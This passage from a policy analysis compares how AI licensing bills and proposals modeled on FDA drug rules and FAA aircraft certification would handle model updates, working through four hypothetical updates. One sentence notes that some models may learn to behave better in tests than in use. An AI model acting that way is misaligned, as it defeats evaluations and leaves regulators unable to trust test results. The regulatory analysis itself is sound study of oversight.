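For new weights, the broad reading is better. The other reading would let a developer submit a cautious early version, wait 90 days and then retrain the model for hacking without telling anyone, which would defeat the purpose of an evaluation before deployment. Both readings cover few changes outside the weights, because the bill regulates models, and a model with a new system prompt or tool is hard to describe as a different model.

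Regulations could settle much of this. The duty to evaluate applies "pursuant to regulations", which the Under Secretary would have to issue within a year of enactment. They might require notice for new weights above a certain amount of retraining and exempt urgent repairs. But since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of June 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation simply because a statute is ambiguous. A developer could argue in court that Congress meant one review per type and that the office had added the other reviews itself. A sentence in the Act itself would be much safer. The US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) includes one on a related point. It expressly counts later fine-tuning towards its compute threshold, whereas S. 5616 refers only to a "total quantity of compute power".

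Until the regulations were issued, most large developers would probably follow the broad reading anyway, given the size of the fines. The office would then receive a notice for almost every set of new weights and have to work out which ones deserved attention.

### The Center for AI Policy's permits

A week before the senators sent their letter, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a complete bill that addressed updates more clearly. *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to run a permit system.

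According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause reading in *RTFB*, the bill sorts AI systems into levels of concern. A system is "high-concern" if it has a capability that could pose major security risks or is at or very near the frontier. Its developer would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. A panel of three randomly chosen officials, helped by private technical evaluators, would decide each application within 60 days, though the bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet this deadline.

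Each permit has its own rule about changes. A deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users, and the developer must apply again if it "substantially" changes either. A training permit covers the features that the developer listed in its application, and the developer needs a new permit to add others. A permit to possess weights covers only those weights. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour punishable by six months to a year in prison.

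These rules can treat the same update differently. A small corrective fine-tune would hardly count as a substantial change, so the deployment permit should remain valid. But fine-tuning produces new weights, and if the permit to hold the old weights covers only those, the developer needs another before it can keep the repaired model on its own servers. Unless the agency took a relaxed view of what counts as the same weights, a developer could make a repair only as fast as the strictest of the three rules allowed.

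Mowshowitz, who broadly supported the bill, found the word "features" hard to interpret. He asked Google's Gemini about the clause, and its answer suggested that a customised chatbot made without retraining would count as an added feature, as possibly would a button for clearing the chat history, but that making the model faster or more efficient would not. Mowshowitz considered this backwards, since efficiency matters more for safety. Gemini's answer has no legal weight, but a company's lawyers would have the same difficulty interpreting the clause.

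He also doubted whether officials would approve trivial changes easily and still examine dangerous ones closely. The bill offers a fast track with a form of under two pages, but its examples are specialised products such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. A small change to a general-purpose chatbot doesn't clearly qualify. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a system better suited to frequent updates. Developers building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically if there was no significant gain in capability, though someone would still have to judge which gains are significant.

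Under the Center for AI Policy's proposal, officials scoring an application for a deployment permit would also consider the developer's plan for preventing later changes, including fine-tuning and plug-ins, from making the system more dangerous. Mowshowitz could not see why this provision was there, since fine-tuning would need a permit anyway. It would likely be useful for changes too small to count as substantial and for changes that customers make. S. 5616 has no comparable provision.

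This coverage requires a large number of permissions. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", the legal term for requiring official permission before publication. If courts accepted that releasing a model is protected speech, requiring a new permit for each substantial change would give developers many more occasions to sue.

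The group's next bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, kept deployment permits but moved most of the testing to private auditors. A federal office would review their findings and could demand further safeguards before issuing a permit, according to the Center for AI Policy's announcement (2025). The bill exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, presumably including start-ups that fine-tune someone else's model. In *Model Legislation*, the group called the bill a template for legislators and said it was more ambitious than anything Congress was discussing in mid-2025.

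### The four test updates under model approval

The table shows the likely treatment of each test update, assuming that the original model has already been through the procedure and that regulations under S. 5616 add no waiting period.

| Update | S. 5616, broad reading | S. 5616, narrow reading | Center for AI Policy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safety repair | Evaluation and notice, then release | Immediate release | Same deployment permit, but perhaps a new permit for the weights |
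| B: point release, better at hacking | Evaluation and notice, with a possible review and prohibition | Immediate release, unless it counts as a new type | New deployment permit |
| C: browser and other tools | Probably no duty | No duty | Probably a new permit |
| D: thirty small fine-tunes | Thirty evaluations and notices | No duty | New permit once the total change is substantial |

For Update A, the delay under the broad reading depends on how long the evaluation takes, because the bill has no exception for emergencies. A developer in a hurry could block the dangerous phrasing with a classifier, which probably requires no notice because it doesn't change the weights, and fine-tune the model later. If the letter's licence applied to each version, the developer would need the regulator's permission before releasing the fine-tuned repair.

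The broad reading of S. 5616 improves on a developer licence most in the case of Update B, because the official evaluation covers cyber risks and the company must use it. The government would learn of the higher scores before release, though perhaps only hours before. Under the Center for AI Policy's permit, the company could not release the model until a panel had decided whether to approve it.

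Update C falls mostly outside S. 5616. The public already had access to the same model, although the office could argue that connecting it to a browser is a new way of providing access. The evaluation also focuses on what a model can "produce" as output, and a model that carries out an attack through a browser may write much the same text as one that only describes the attack. The Center for AI Policy's clause on added features fits this update much better, though it also covers some harmless buttons.

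Under the broad reading, Update D would generate a notice about every twelve days. If the office reviewed every version and took the full 90 days each time, it would have seven or eight reviews of the same product open at once. But it would have a good chance of noticing the drift, because the bill's baseline is what a person could do with no frontier model at all. That baseline is the same for the thirtieth version as for the first, so the office would assess the accumulated risk, not just the latest increase. This helps only if the requests the model has stopped refusing concern weapons or hacking. The Center for AI Policy's permit covers a wider range of behaviour. It applies to a specific final version, so the natural comparison for an update is with that version rather than the previous fine-tune.

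## Drug regulation as a model: changes graded by risk

Under S. 5616, an update is either evaluated as if it were a new model or let through without review. US drug law has options in between. A company that changes an approved medicine usually applies to amend the existing approval, and how long it must wait depends on how likely the change is to do harm. Calls for an "FDA for AI" usually refer to the trials before a drug goes on sale, but for models that change every few weeks, the FDA's rules for drugs already on sale matter at least as much.

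### How the FDA grades a change

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company submits a new drug application (NDA). The FDA's approval covers the product described in the application, including its inactive ingredients, manufacturing process and label. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR, 21 CFR 314.70) sets the rules for later changes. Most of its current text dates from the FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004), which implemented a 1997 Act.

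The company must tell the FDA about every change to a condition in the approved application, unless the application already allows for it. It must also assess the effects of a manufacturing change before selling any drug made with it. How serious a change is depends mainly on its potential to harm the drug's "identity, strength, quality, purity, or potency", as far as these affect safety or effectiveness. For more serious changes, the company files a supplement, which is an application to amend the approval.

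| Grade | Which changes | When the company may sell the changed product | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Substantial potential for harm | After the FDA approves a supplement | New formulation, a step that may affect sterility |
| 30-day wait | Moderate potential for harm | 30 days after the FDA receives a supplement, unless it objects | Equipment of a different design for making a protein drug |
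| Immediate release | Categories the FDA has designated | As soon as the FDA receives a supplement | Tighter quality controls, stronger warnings |
| Annual report | Minimal potential for harm | At once, with a description in the next annual report | Removing a colouring, replacing a machine with one of the same design |

The company grades its own change, but the FDA can correct the grade. During the 30-day wait, the agency can block the sale of the changed product by replying that the change needs prior approval or that information is missing. If it rejects a supplement after the changed product has gone on sale, it can order the company to stop distributing products made with the manufacturing change.

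A lower risk grade mostly shortens the wait. A 30-day supplement must contain the same description, studies and data as a prior-approval supplement, and even the annual report must include data from the tests the company ran. A graded system for AI modeled on this one would still require developers to test small updates.

For labels, the rules depend on whether a change makes the label stricter, as well as on the size of the change. The FDA must normally approve a new label before the company uses it. But a company with new evidence that its drug causes a side effect may add or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives the supplement. It may do the same to make dosage instructions safer or to delete unsupported claims. It must wait for approval to weaken a warning, and to make most changes to the "Highlights", the summary at the top of a prescription drug's label, even if they make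 it stricter.

Some changes are too great for a supplement. Section 314.70 sets this limit expressly only for 505(b)(2) applications, which rely at least partly on studies by others. The holder of such an approval needs a new application to change the active ingredient, the dosage form or the route of administration (such as an injection instead of a tablet), or to change the inactive ingredients in a way that requires a new clinical study of safety or effectiveness. A different strength of the same drug can go in a supplement.

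### What the FDA-for-AI proposals say about changes

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, recommends that a regulator approve foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT-4) before wide release. The paper draws on the FDA's treatment of high-risk medical software, whose makers can submit a plan for later changes with their application and then need new approval only for a new use. It does not discuss the four grades of drug changes.

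Stein and Dunlop propose something similar but weaker for foundation models. As part of the first risk assessment, developers would document and share "planned and foreseeable modifications". A "substantial modification" outside that list "should trigger additional safety checks", such as an outside audit or red-teaming. Stein and Dunlop don't say whether the modified model needs approval again, or whether it must stay off the market during the checks, and they leave regulators to define which changes count as substantial. Under the proposal as written, a developer could release a heavily retrained model, commission an audit the same day and comply. Stein and Dunlop do warn that developers might underreport changes to avoid the cost, as has happened in aviation.

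They would also require a second approval, from the sector's own regulator, before anyone used a foundation model in a critical field such as energy. They do not specify whether that approval would remain valid after the underlying model changes. If it lapsed each time, one update by OpenAI could require every power company using the model to seek its regulator's approval again.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more doubtful that drug-style approval suits base models at all. It calls a drug "a fixed object" and AI systems "inherently variable", partly because developers update them so often. It suggests continuous monitoring, perhaps with methods from financial regulation, but says that how to do this well "needs more deliberation". Its discussion of monitoring gives no rule for when an updated system should return for approval. It argues that FDA methods work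 best for a particular application, because a regulator can check whether the product is safe and does its job, whereas nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.

AI Now also warns that the FDA's power drops significantly once a drug is on sale. An AI regulator with the same powers would be weakest after a model's release, when most changes to it happen. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study that supports this concern. Companies had made 85 commitments to do follow-up research on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26. A graded system that lets developers release changes first and report them later would need much better compliance.

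Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs. He and Ezell give the most careful account of why a rule for updates is hard to write, though they don't propose one.

### Which changes make a new product

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs partly because the regulator can identify what it is approving, the molecule. With AI, many people between the developer and the user can alter the product and so change its risks. This makes it harder to define "what counts as a 'new' unit", which Ball and Ramakrishnan also gave as a reason for regulating companies instead. Conversely, a newly trained model with the same design and data as an existing one might not deserve to count as new.

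An unclear definition also weakens the evidence that a regulator collects after approval. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same substance. Reports about an AI model can be pooled only if they concern versions that behave alike. AI Now proposes monitoring as the remedy for frequent updates, but those updates undermine the monitoring. In Update D, the series of thirty small fine-tunes, complaints from January would be about a noticeably different model from the one on sale in December.

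Carpenter and Ezell themselves provide part of the reply when they point out that the law helped to create the unit in drug regulation. The FDA works with legal categories such as "new molecular entity", and under the 505(b)(2) list, a tablet and an injection with the same active ingredient are different drugs. An AI statute could likewise define the approved product as a particular set of weights together with its safeguards and tools. Legislators can always write such a definition, but it is harder to write one that separates dangerous changes from harmless ones.

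Even with a good definition, the regulator might never see the changed model. Carpenter and Ezell describe a case in which the regulator has full information about the original version when it decides, but none about the modified one. This is most likely when a developer publishes weights and another firm retrains them. That firm may lack the money, expertise and inside knowledge to test the result. Cloud companies might notice the computing power used to train a new frontier model, but a small fine-tune wouldn't stand out. The problem is much smaller for a model behind an API, because the developer makes the changes and the regulator knows where to find that developer.

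Developers that frequently seek approval also have a reason to be honest. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they try to keep the FDA's trust for the next application. If Anthropic were caught labelling a major change as a minor one, then at its 2026 pace it would return to the regulator with another launch within weeks, and could expect closer scrutiny. That prospect would do little to restrain a firm that fine-tunes one downloaded model and never applies for approval.

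Carpenter and Ezell reply more broadly that regulators learn. The 1906 drug law let the government act against medicines only after they went on sale. The law began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as the science of testing improved. An AI regulator could start by collecting reports on all updates, find out which kinds cause trouble, and grade them on that evidence. Carpenter and Ezell add that gradual learning is a poor plan if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

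### Does approval delay safety repairs?

A regulator that must approve every changed model must also approve repairs, and the developer can lawfully keep selling the faulty version while the regulator decides. If the repair in Update A needed a new deployment permit under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, officials could take up to 60 days to decide, and during that time anyone who knew the phrasing that defeats the safeguards could keep using it.

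Critics complain more broadly that approval is too slow for AI. Mark and Scher, who favour approval, concede that administrative procedure may not keep up with the technology, though they worry mainly about how long agencies take to write rules. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues instead for voluntary testing and "rapid response to concrete threats".

An approval system can let safety changes take effect before it reviews them, which answers much of this objection. Under the FDA's rules for warnings, the company makes the change at once and the agency reviews the supplement afterwards. For a change that does need prior approval, the company can request faster review on public health grounds, or because delay would cause it extraordinary hardship. S. 5616 had neither provision, but a legislature could copy both into an AI law in a few sentences.

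The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a corrective fine-tune changes the product itself, while a stronger drug warning changes only what doctors and patients read. The nearest AI equivalent of a warning is a notice to users, and the nearest equivalent of a tighter quality control is probably a new classifier, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A regulator could let developers add either one immediately, since a mistake would usually result in some legitimate requests being refused.

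Fine-tunes need more caution because a well-intentioned change can still have unsafe results, as OpenAI found with the o4-mini update it withdrew in June 2025. A sensible rule might let a developer release a corrective fine-tune as soon as it sent the regulator test results showing that the flaw was fixed and that a standard set of other risks had not grown. The repair would then be delayed only by the tests, which might take hours, instead of by a review.

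Developers could abuse an immediate grade by bundling a more capable model with a repair. A supplement to a drug application must list all the changes it contains. An AI rule could require the same list and grade the whole release by its riskiest change. A developer that wanted to ship a repair immediately would then have to release it separately.

Ordering a developer to withdraw a faulty fix is also more awkward than stopping a bad batch of tablets, because the obvious replacement would be the earlier version, with its known flaw. The regulator would need the power to make the developer temporarily block the dangerous requests while it worked on another fix.

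### Chemistry is a better guide than a change log

The grades for drug changes depend on a link between what a product is made of and what it does. If a changed tablet has the same identity, strength and purity as the old one, the original clinical trial results still apply to it fairly well. The company can check these properties in a laboratory without repeating the trials. The FDA can therefore sort many changes by description. For example, a company that replaces a machine with another of the same design reports the change in its annual report.

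Developers have no laboratory test to show that two sets of weights will behave alike. A description such as "retrained for coding" includes the purpose of the change and perhaps the data, but little about side effects. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in the company's own tests but still flattered users. This case and the o4-mini one show that a description can mislead even the people who know the model best, though two incidents are too few to show how often this happens.

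Carpenter and Ezell consider measuring risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI, greater than defining the product. Drug reviewers know where to look for most dangers, such as liver damage, and have statistics on how often they occur. AI evaluators have no settled list of dangers and no comparable statistics. Some models may also learn to behave better in tests than in use, and a misleading test would put an update in the wrong risk grade.

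Section 314.70 is stricter about medicines whose composition is hard to describe, such as natural products and proteins that manufacturers grow in living cells. A new cell line or source material needs prior approval, and switching to equipment of a different design requires a 30-day wait even if the process stays the same. In effect, the FDA relies on a stable process because the product is difficult to characterise fully. AI models resemble these medicines more than they resemble tablets, since developers understand how they trained a model better than they understand the result. But if new training data were treated like a new cell line, nearly every fine-tune would need prior approval, and there would be little point in grading changes by risk.

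A better plan would be to grade an update by its measured effects. The developer would run the same tests on each version and compare the results with those of the approved model, and a large enough difference would move the update to a higher grade. But the developer would have to test each update before knowing its grade, and the method would miss any change in behaviour the tests didn't cover.

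Grading changes by risk also depends on their coming one at a time. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that a model able to keep learning in use could change until its "original safety evaluations lose relevance". Its developer would have no obvious time to file a supplement. The regulator could instead require tests at fixed intervals and limit how far the model may drift between them.

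### The four test updates under the drug grades

An AI regulator could adopt the four grades but judge each change by its potential to increase a model's dangerous abilities or weaken its safeguards.

Update A, the safety repair, could fall into either of two grades. Its purpose resembles that of a stronger warning, which should go out immediately, but its method resembles a new formulation, which needs prior approval however good the reason. The drug rules don't resolve this because a stronger warning doesn't alter the drug itself. Unless an AI rule explicitly placed corrective fine-tunes in the immediate grade, subject to the testing condition, the developer would have to request expedited review and wait.

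Update B, the point release that is better at hacking, belongs under prior approval. But a developer that saw it as a coding improvement and hadn't tested its hacking ability might file it as a moderate change and start the 30-day wait. The regulator could reclassify it during those 30 days if the filing included hacking scores, but the drug rule requires companies to submit only the studies they performed. An AI regulator would need to specify hacking tests for every point release, whatever its stated purpose.

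Even the 30-day wait would slow developers considerably. If OpenAI had filed GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026, the day it launched, customers would have received it on 29 October. That delay might be reasonable for a model with new abilities, but many point releases would turn out to be harmless.

Update C, which adds a browser and other tools, resembles a change in a drug's route of administration. The model is the same, as the active ingredient is the same in a tablet and an injection, but it acts on the world in a different way. Under the 505(b)(2) list, a new route for a drug of this kind requires a whole new application. Treating every new tool that way would be excessive, since a calculator adds far less risk than a browser with access to a user's accounts. The analogy still supports a rule that covers how a model can act as well as what its weights contain. S. 5616 mostly lacked such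 a rule.

Each of the thirty fine-tunes in Update D would look minimal and go in the annual report, so the first could be in use for almost a year before the regulator heard of it. The report would list all thirty together, with dates and test data, so a careful reader might notice the trend. But the drug regulation has no express rule for adding minor changes together, and nothing in it would move the series to a higher grade.

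The FDA has seen this kind of drift in medical devices. It clears some new devices because they resemble one already on the market, and the next device can then be cleared because it resembles the new one. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites reviews that found "predicate creep", in which devices had moved slowly away from the use the FDA first approved over several generations of these comparisons. Comparing each version with the last fully reviewed one would guard against this too, if developers had to seek prior approval once the total difference became substantial. In Update D, that point might come at the twelfth fine-tune or the twenty-fifth, depending on how quickly the refusals weakened.

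## Aircraft certification as a model: approved designs and later changes

The drug regulation has no express rule for adding small changes together, but US aviation law does. A manufacturer that wants to make an aircraft 5% heavier may have to count the weight it added in earlier changes. Aviation law also has a rule on whether a changed design must meet safety standards that took effect after the original approval. *Certified Safe*, the most detailed plan for applying aircraft certification to frontier AI, copies much of the process but neither rule.

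### How the FAA approves changes to a design

A type certificate is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) approval of a design for an aircraft, engine or propeller. Each certificate has a certification basis, the list of safety requirements the design had to meet. These requirements can be very specific. For example, emergency lights in a large passenger aircraft must give enough light for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing.

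*Changes to Type Certificates* (eCFR) divides design changes into minor and major. A change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. A manufacturer can get a minor change approved, using a method acceptable to the FAA, before sending the agency any data. For a major change, the manufacturer must submit data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the requirements, and certify that it has done so.

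Under section 21.101, a changed aircraft must by default meet the edition of the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. The manufacturer may use an older edition if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant". It may also do so for parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect, or where the newer standard would add little to safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. Pressurising an unpressurised fuselage, for example, is a significant change.

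Under section 21.19 (eCFR, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*), a manufacturer needs a new type certificate, rather than an amended one, if a change is so extensive that it requires a "substantially complete investigation" of compliance.

| Class of change | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on airworthiness | Approval by a method the FAA accepts |
| Major but not significant | Appreciable effect, but the basic design and assumptions still hold | FAA approval, usually under the existing standards |
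| Significant | Configuration, construction or assumptions no longer hold | FAA approval under the latest standards, with exceptions |
| Substantial | Needs a substantially complete investigation | New type certificate |

The manufacturer proposes whether a change is significant, and the FAA makes the final decision. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) includes long tables of examples to help classify changes. It also warns against relying on model names, since very different aircraft can share a name and nearly identical ones can have different names. The same caution would apply to the names of AI models.

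The present rule dates from 2000, when the FAA explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to earlier ones. A series of modest changes could produce a substantially different aircraft that still met only the old standards. The rule therefore requires the FAA to consider each change together with all previous relevant ones. In the FAA's example, a manufacturer proposes a 5% weight increase after earlier increases of 4% and 3%, and the agency treats the proposal as an increase of about 12%. The FAA counts changes made since the manufacturer last updated the standards for the affected part of the aircraft.

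A change can also affect parts the manufacturer hasn't touched. If the manufacturer adds a fuel tank, the existing tanks may need to be reviewed again because fuel now moves through the system differently. To keep the old standards for a part of the aircraft, the manufacturer must justify its view that the change doesn't affect that part.

Even in aviation, these categories are hard to apply. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered a review of the rule, and the FAA set up an advisory committee in 2024. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) found that the FAA's definition of "assumptions used for certification" was difficult to apply consistently, especially outside the published examples. Some people apparently saw it as a "wild card" for classifying changes as significant. The committee recommended new definitions of more than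 a dozen terms. AI regulators would have to start without decades of published examples.

### Certification in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, which could be part of the Department of Energy. Its certification process applies to models that a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for fine-tuning. The regulator could apply the threshold flexibly, for example by including a smaller model with an unusual design.

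To get a training authorisation, the developer describes the model's design and data and forecasts how capable the model will be at a series of checkpoints, the points in training when the developer saves and tests an intermediate version. If the test results fall outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its later forecasts, and the regulator may demand stronger security. The regulator could halt training if, for example, the model matched the best existing models a third of the way through and looked likely to improve much further.

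During training, the developer and the regulator work out the certification basis. As in aviation, it combines standard requirements with special conditions for unusual features. The Airbus A380 had 32 such conditions. If tests showed that an AI model could browse the internet by itself, the regulator might require it to obey robots.txt files, which list the pages a website wants automated visitors to avoid. The regulator later repeats a sample of the developer's experiments, with full access to the model's weights.

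A developer that changes the model at this stage must repeat "a large representative sample" of all the tests it has already run. *Certified Safe* advises avoiding such changes where possible. If the model fails a requirement, the developer might prefer to ask for permission to deploy it more narrowly. Retesting is not always expensive, however, because the main expense of many automated tests is setting them up.

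Once the model has met every requirement, the regulator issues two documents. The model deployment card sets out the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. It might specify which customers can have access, require an emergency shutdown procedure, or set security standards for data centres. The instructions for continued safety apply after release and require periodic tests of the model's capabilities, reports of harmful incidents and near misses, and inspections whose frequency depends on the risk. After an inspection, the regulator may fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

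### Updates after approval

*Certified Safe* does not require certificates to be renewed regularly, citing the speed of AI progress. When Salvador wrote it in August 2024, developers were releasing a new generation of models every one to two years, so he may have expected each model to be replaced before renewal would matter. But if certificates don't expire, the regulator has no set time to re-examine a model that has changed a great deal.

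The only change after release that the plan expressly covers is fine-tuning to fix safety or security problems. The developer must notify the regulator when it plans such fine-tuning. Deployment "should not generally be paused", and "depending on the significance of changes", a representative sample of evaluations takes place while the public continues to use the model.

Notice at the planning stage gives the regulator some warning, though the plan sets no minimum period between notice and release. The regulator has no separate right to object, but it could presumably suspend the certificate in a serious case. This arrangement is sensible for urgent repairs.

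Because the rules are stricter for changes made before approval, developers have an incentive to keep quiet about flaws until after it. A developer that retrains its model to fix a flaw a week before approval must repeat a large sample of its tests. If it waits until a week after approval, it can make the same repair with only a notice and perhaps a small sample. The regulator could remove this incentive by requiring developers to disclose known flaws before approval and letting them make urgent repairs on the same terms before and after it.

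### Who decides how much to test again?

*Certified Safe* doesn't specify who judges the significance of a change or who chooses the sample of tests to repeat. If the developer does both, it can describe a heavy retraining as a small fix and repeat only a few tests. It would work better to follow the FAA and have the developer propose a classification and the regulator decide. For an urgent repair, the regulator could decide after release, and its decision would determine only how much testing followed.

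"Significance" could also mean the computing power used, the number of weights altered or the change in behaviour. The change in behaviour matters most for safety, but the developer would have to test the update before knowing how significant it was, as with drug-style grades based on measured effects. A practical solution would be to run a fixed set of cheap automated tests on every version and use the results to decide whether to repeat the expensive ones.

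That would also make up for the weakness of sampling. Suppose the original approval involved 200 tests, and a fine-tune has caused a problem that only one of them would reveal. A random sample of 20 tests has a 10% chance of including that one. If five of the tests would reveal the problem, the chance of including at least one rises to about 41%. Experts choosing a representative sample might do better, but they would tend to choose tests related to the purpose of the change, and an unexpected effect may well appear in other areas. Even all 200 tests would miss a problem that none of them measures, as OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its 2025 update to GPT-4o. To find such problems, the regulator would depend on incident reports and on new tests at the next periodic evaluation.

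### Updates that add capability

The larger omission is updates that make a model more capable. The notice procedure covers fine-tuning "for this purpose", meaning safety and security, so it doesn't cover retraining a model to code better. *Certified Safe* elsewhere treats it as a serious offence to get one model certified and then deploy another, "potentially derivative" one. A developer that retrained a certified model for coding would therefore probably have to get the new version certified before release.

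The plan doesn't make clear how much of the process would have to be repeated. Since the threshold includes fine-tuning, the retrained model is still above 10²⁶ operations, and read literally, the plan would require a new training authorisation even for a tiny fine-tune. Most projects would also need a board of officials and independent experts, "perhaps with the exception of small-scale changes to currently-existing models", so small changes seem to go through certification without a board. The plan doesn't define "small-scale", and because the board normally decides whether a project passes each stage, someone else would have to make those decisions.

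The aviation classes could fill this gap, but developers and regulators would first have to agree on what counts as a substantial change. Under the FAA's guidance, the question is whether the methods that proved the old design safe can still support an argument that the new one is similar. A developer can usually run the same tests on a retrained model, so by that standard few updates would need a new certificate. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee would instead treat a change as substantial if the manufacturer had to replace nearly all its compliance data. Retraining changes the weights, so strictly speaking no old test result describes the new model. Applied literally, the committee's definition would make almost every retrained version a new product.

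### Which edition of the standards applies?

Suppose a regulator certifies a model in January and adopts harder hacking tests in June, and the developer releases an updated version in September. *Certified Safe* expects requirements to change, because AI benchmarks usually become too easy to be useful within a few years, but it doesn't specify whether the September version must meet the January requirements or the June ones. The periodic evaluations would use the latest techniques for drawing out a model's abilities and might well reveal a new danger, but the plan doesn't make passing the June tests a condition of keeping the certificate.

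Under a rule like section 21.101, a significant update would have to pass the June tests, while a lesser one could still be held to the January tests. A developer could no longer avoid newer standards for years by building on the same approved base, as aircraft manufacturers could before 2000. Such a rule seems a clear improvement on *Certified Safe*.

However, the rule could delay worthwhile safety improvements, because a developer could avoid the June tests by continuing to sell the January version under the January standards. The FAA's exceptions reduce this problem in aviation. A manufacturer can argue that meeting a new standard would cost far too much for a very small gain in safety, though it can't cite its own size or finances. It can also rely on a good service record, unless the FAA issued the new standard to address a deficiency in that design. The FAA can also act before the manufacturer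 proposes a change, by issuing an airworthiness directive about an unsafe condition and requiring a corrected design. An AI regulator would need a similar power over old models that remain on sale.

The exception for unaffected parts would be much harder to copy. An engineer can often explain why a new cabin interior has no effect on the engines. A developer can't usually point to a part of a model that fine-tuning hasn't affected, because the same weights contribute to many kinds of behaviour. If developers had to prove that an area was unaffected, as manufacturers do, they would need tests to do it, and they might as well run the current tests.

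An AI regulator would also have to keep applications valid for less time than aviation does. An application to change a large passenger aircraft stays valid for five years, so the changed design may reach the market under standards that are five years old. A limit of a few months would be more reasonable for AI.

Developers could plan better if the regulator judged the size of an update separately from how much the standards had changed. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee wants a similar separation in aviation, where section 21.101 currently lets rule revisions influence whether a change is significant.

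### The four test updates

*Certified Safe* handles Update A, the safety repair, better than it handles the other updates. The developer notifies the regulator, fine-tunes the model and releases it, and the sampled tests follow. Aviation law is stricter, because a fine-tune that changes what a model refuses would probably have an "appreciable effect" on how it operates. That would make it a major change, which requires approval before release.

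Update B, the point release that is better at hacking, would probably need certification under *Certified Safe*, though perhaps without a board. Under the aviation rules, the developer might call it a major but not significant change, since it has the same base model and a modest purpose. But if the regulator had certified the original partly because it was poor at hacking, that assumption would no longer hold, so the update would automatically be significant and would have to meet the latest standards. This test works only if the certificate records the assumptions behind it, which an AI regulator could easily require.

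Under *Certified Safe*, how Update C is treated depends on the wording of the deployment card. The plan regulates the model, not the systems built around it. Even so, a card that allowed only a text chat service would make it illegal to connect the model to a browser, while one that allowed API access in general might not. A developer whose card was too narrow would have to ask for a wider one, but the plan describes no procedure for amending a card after release. Aviation law covers this sort of change more clearly, because a change in how an aircraft operates can be significant. The FAA's examples include adapting a land-based aeroplane to operate from water.

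Aviation's rule on accumulated changes is most useful for Update D. Suppose each of the thirty fine-tunes raises the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by half a percentage point, and the regulator treats a rise of five points as significant. The running total would reach that threshold at the tenth fine-tune. *Certified Safe* doesn't include a running total. Its periodic evaluations might still detect the drift if they measured that share again and compared it with a maximum set in the certification basis, but the plan doesn't specify how often those evaluations take place.

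An AI regulator would need to choose carefully when to restart the count. In aviation, it restarts once the manufacturer brings the affected part of the aircraft up to newer standards. If a developer brought its model up to newer standards after the ninth fine-tune, and those standards didn't require measuring refusals, the next nine could add another four and a half points without reaching the threshold. The regulator could prevent this by also testing later versions against the one it first certified.

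## Tests of whether a change needs a new review

The drug grades and the aviation classes both use a materiality test to decide which changes need closer review. An AI regulator could base its test on the computing power used for the change, the model's measured abilities, or the argument that the model is safe. Legislators could also write a general phrase such as "substantially modified" into the law and leave others to interpret it.

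Versions of these tests already appear in European guidance and in laws in California and New York. They determine who must document, assess or disclose something about a model. None of them is part of a licence, so a developer that meets those duties can release an update without waiting for a regulator's permission. Legislators could use the same tests in a licensing law, but developers would then gain much more by concluding that a change didn't need a new review.

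### Computing power added to a model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act recognises that another company may fine-tune a model into a new one, but doesn't specify when that company becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier, meaning a company that alters somebody else's model, as a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

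The threshold is a fraction because retraining a large model takes more computing power than retraining a small one on the same data. The Commission expects a modification above one third to change a model's risks in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee, so it makes the modifier responsible for those risks.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold would be 10²⁶.

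| Operations used by the modifier | Share of original training | Original figure known | Original figure unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.03% | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7% | Not a provider | Provider |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 30% | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 40% | Provider | Provider |

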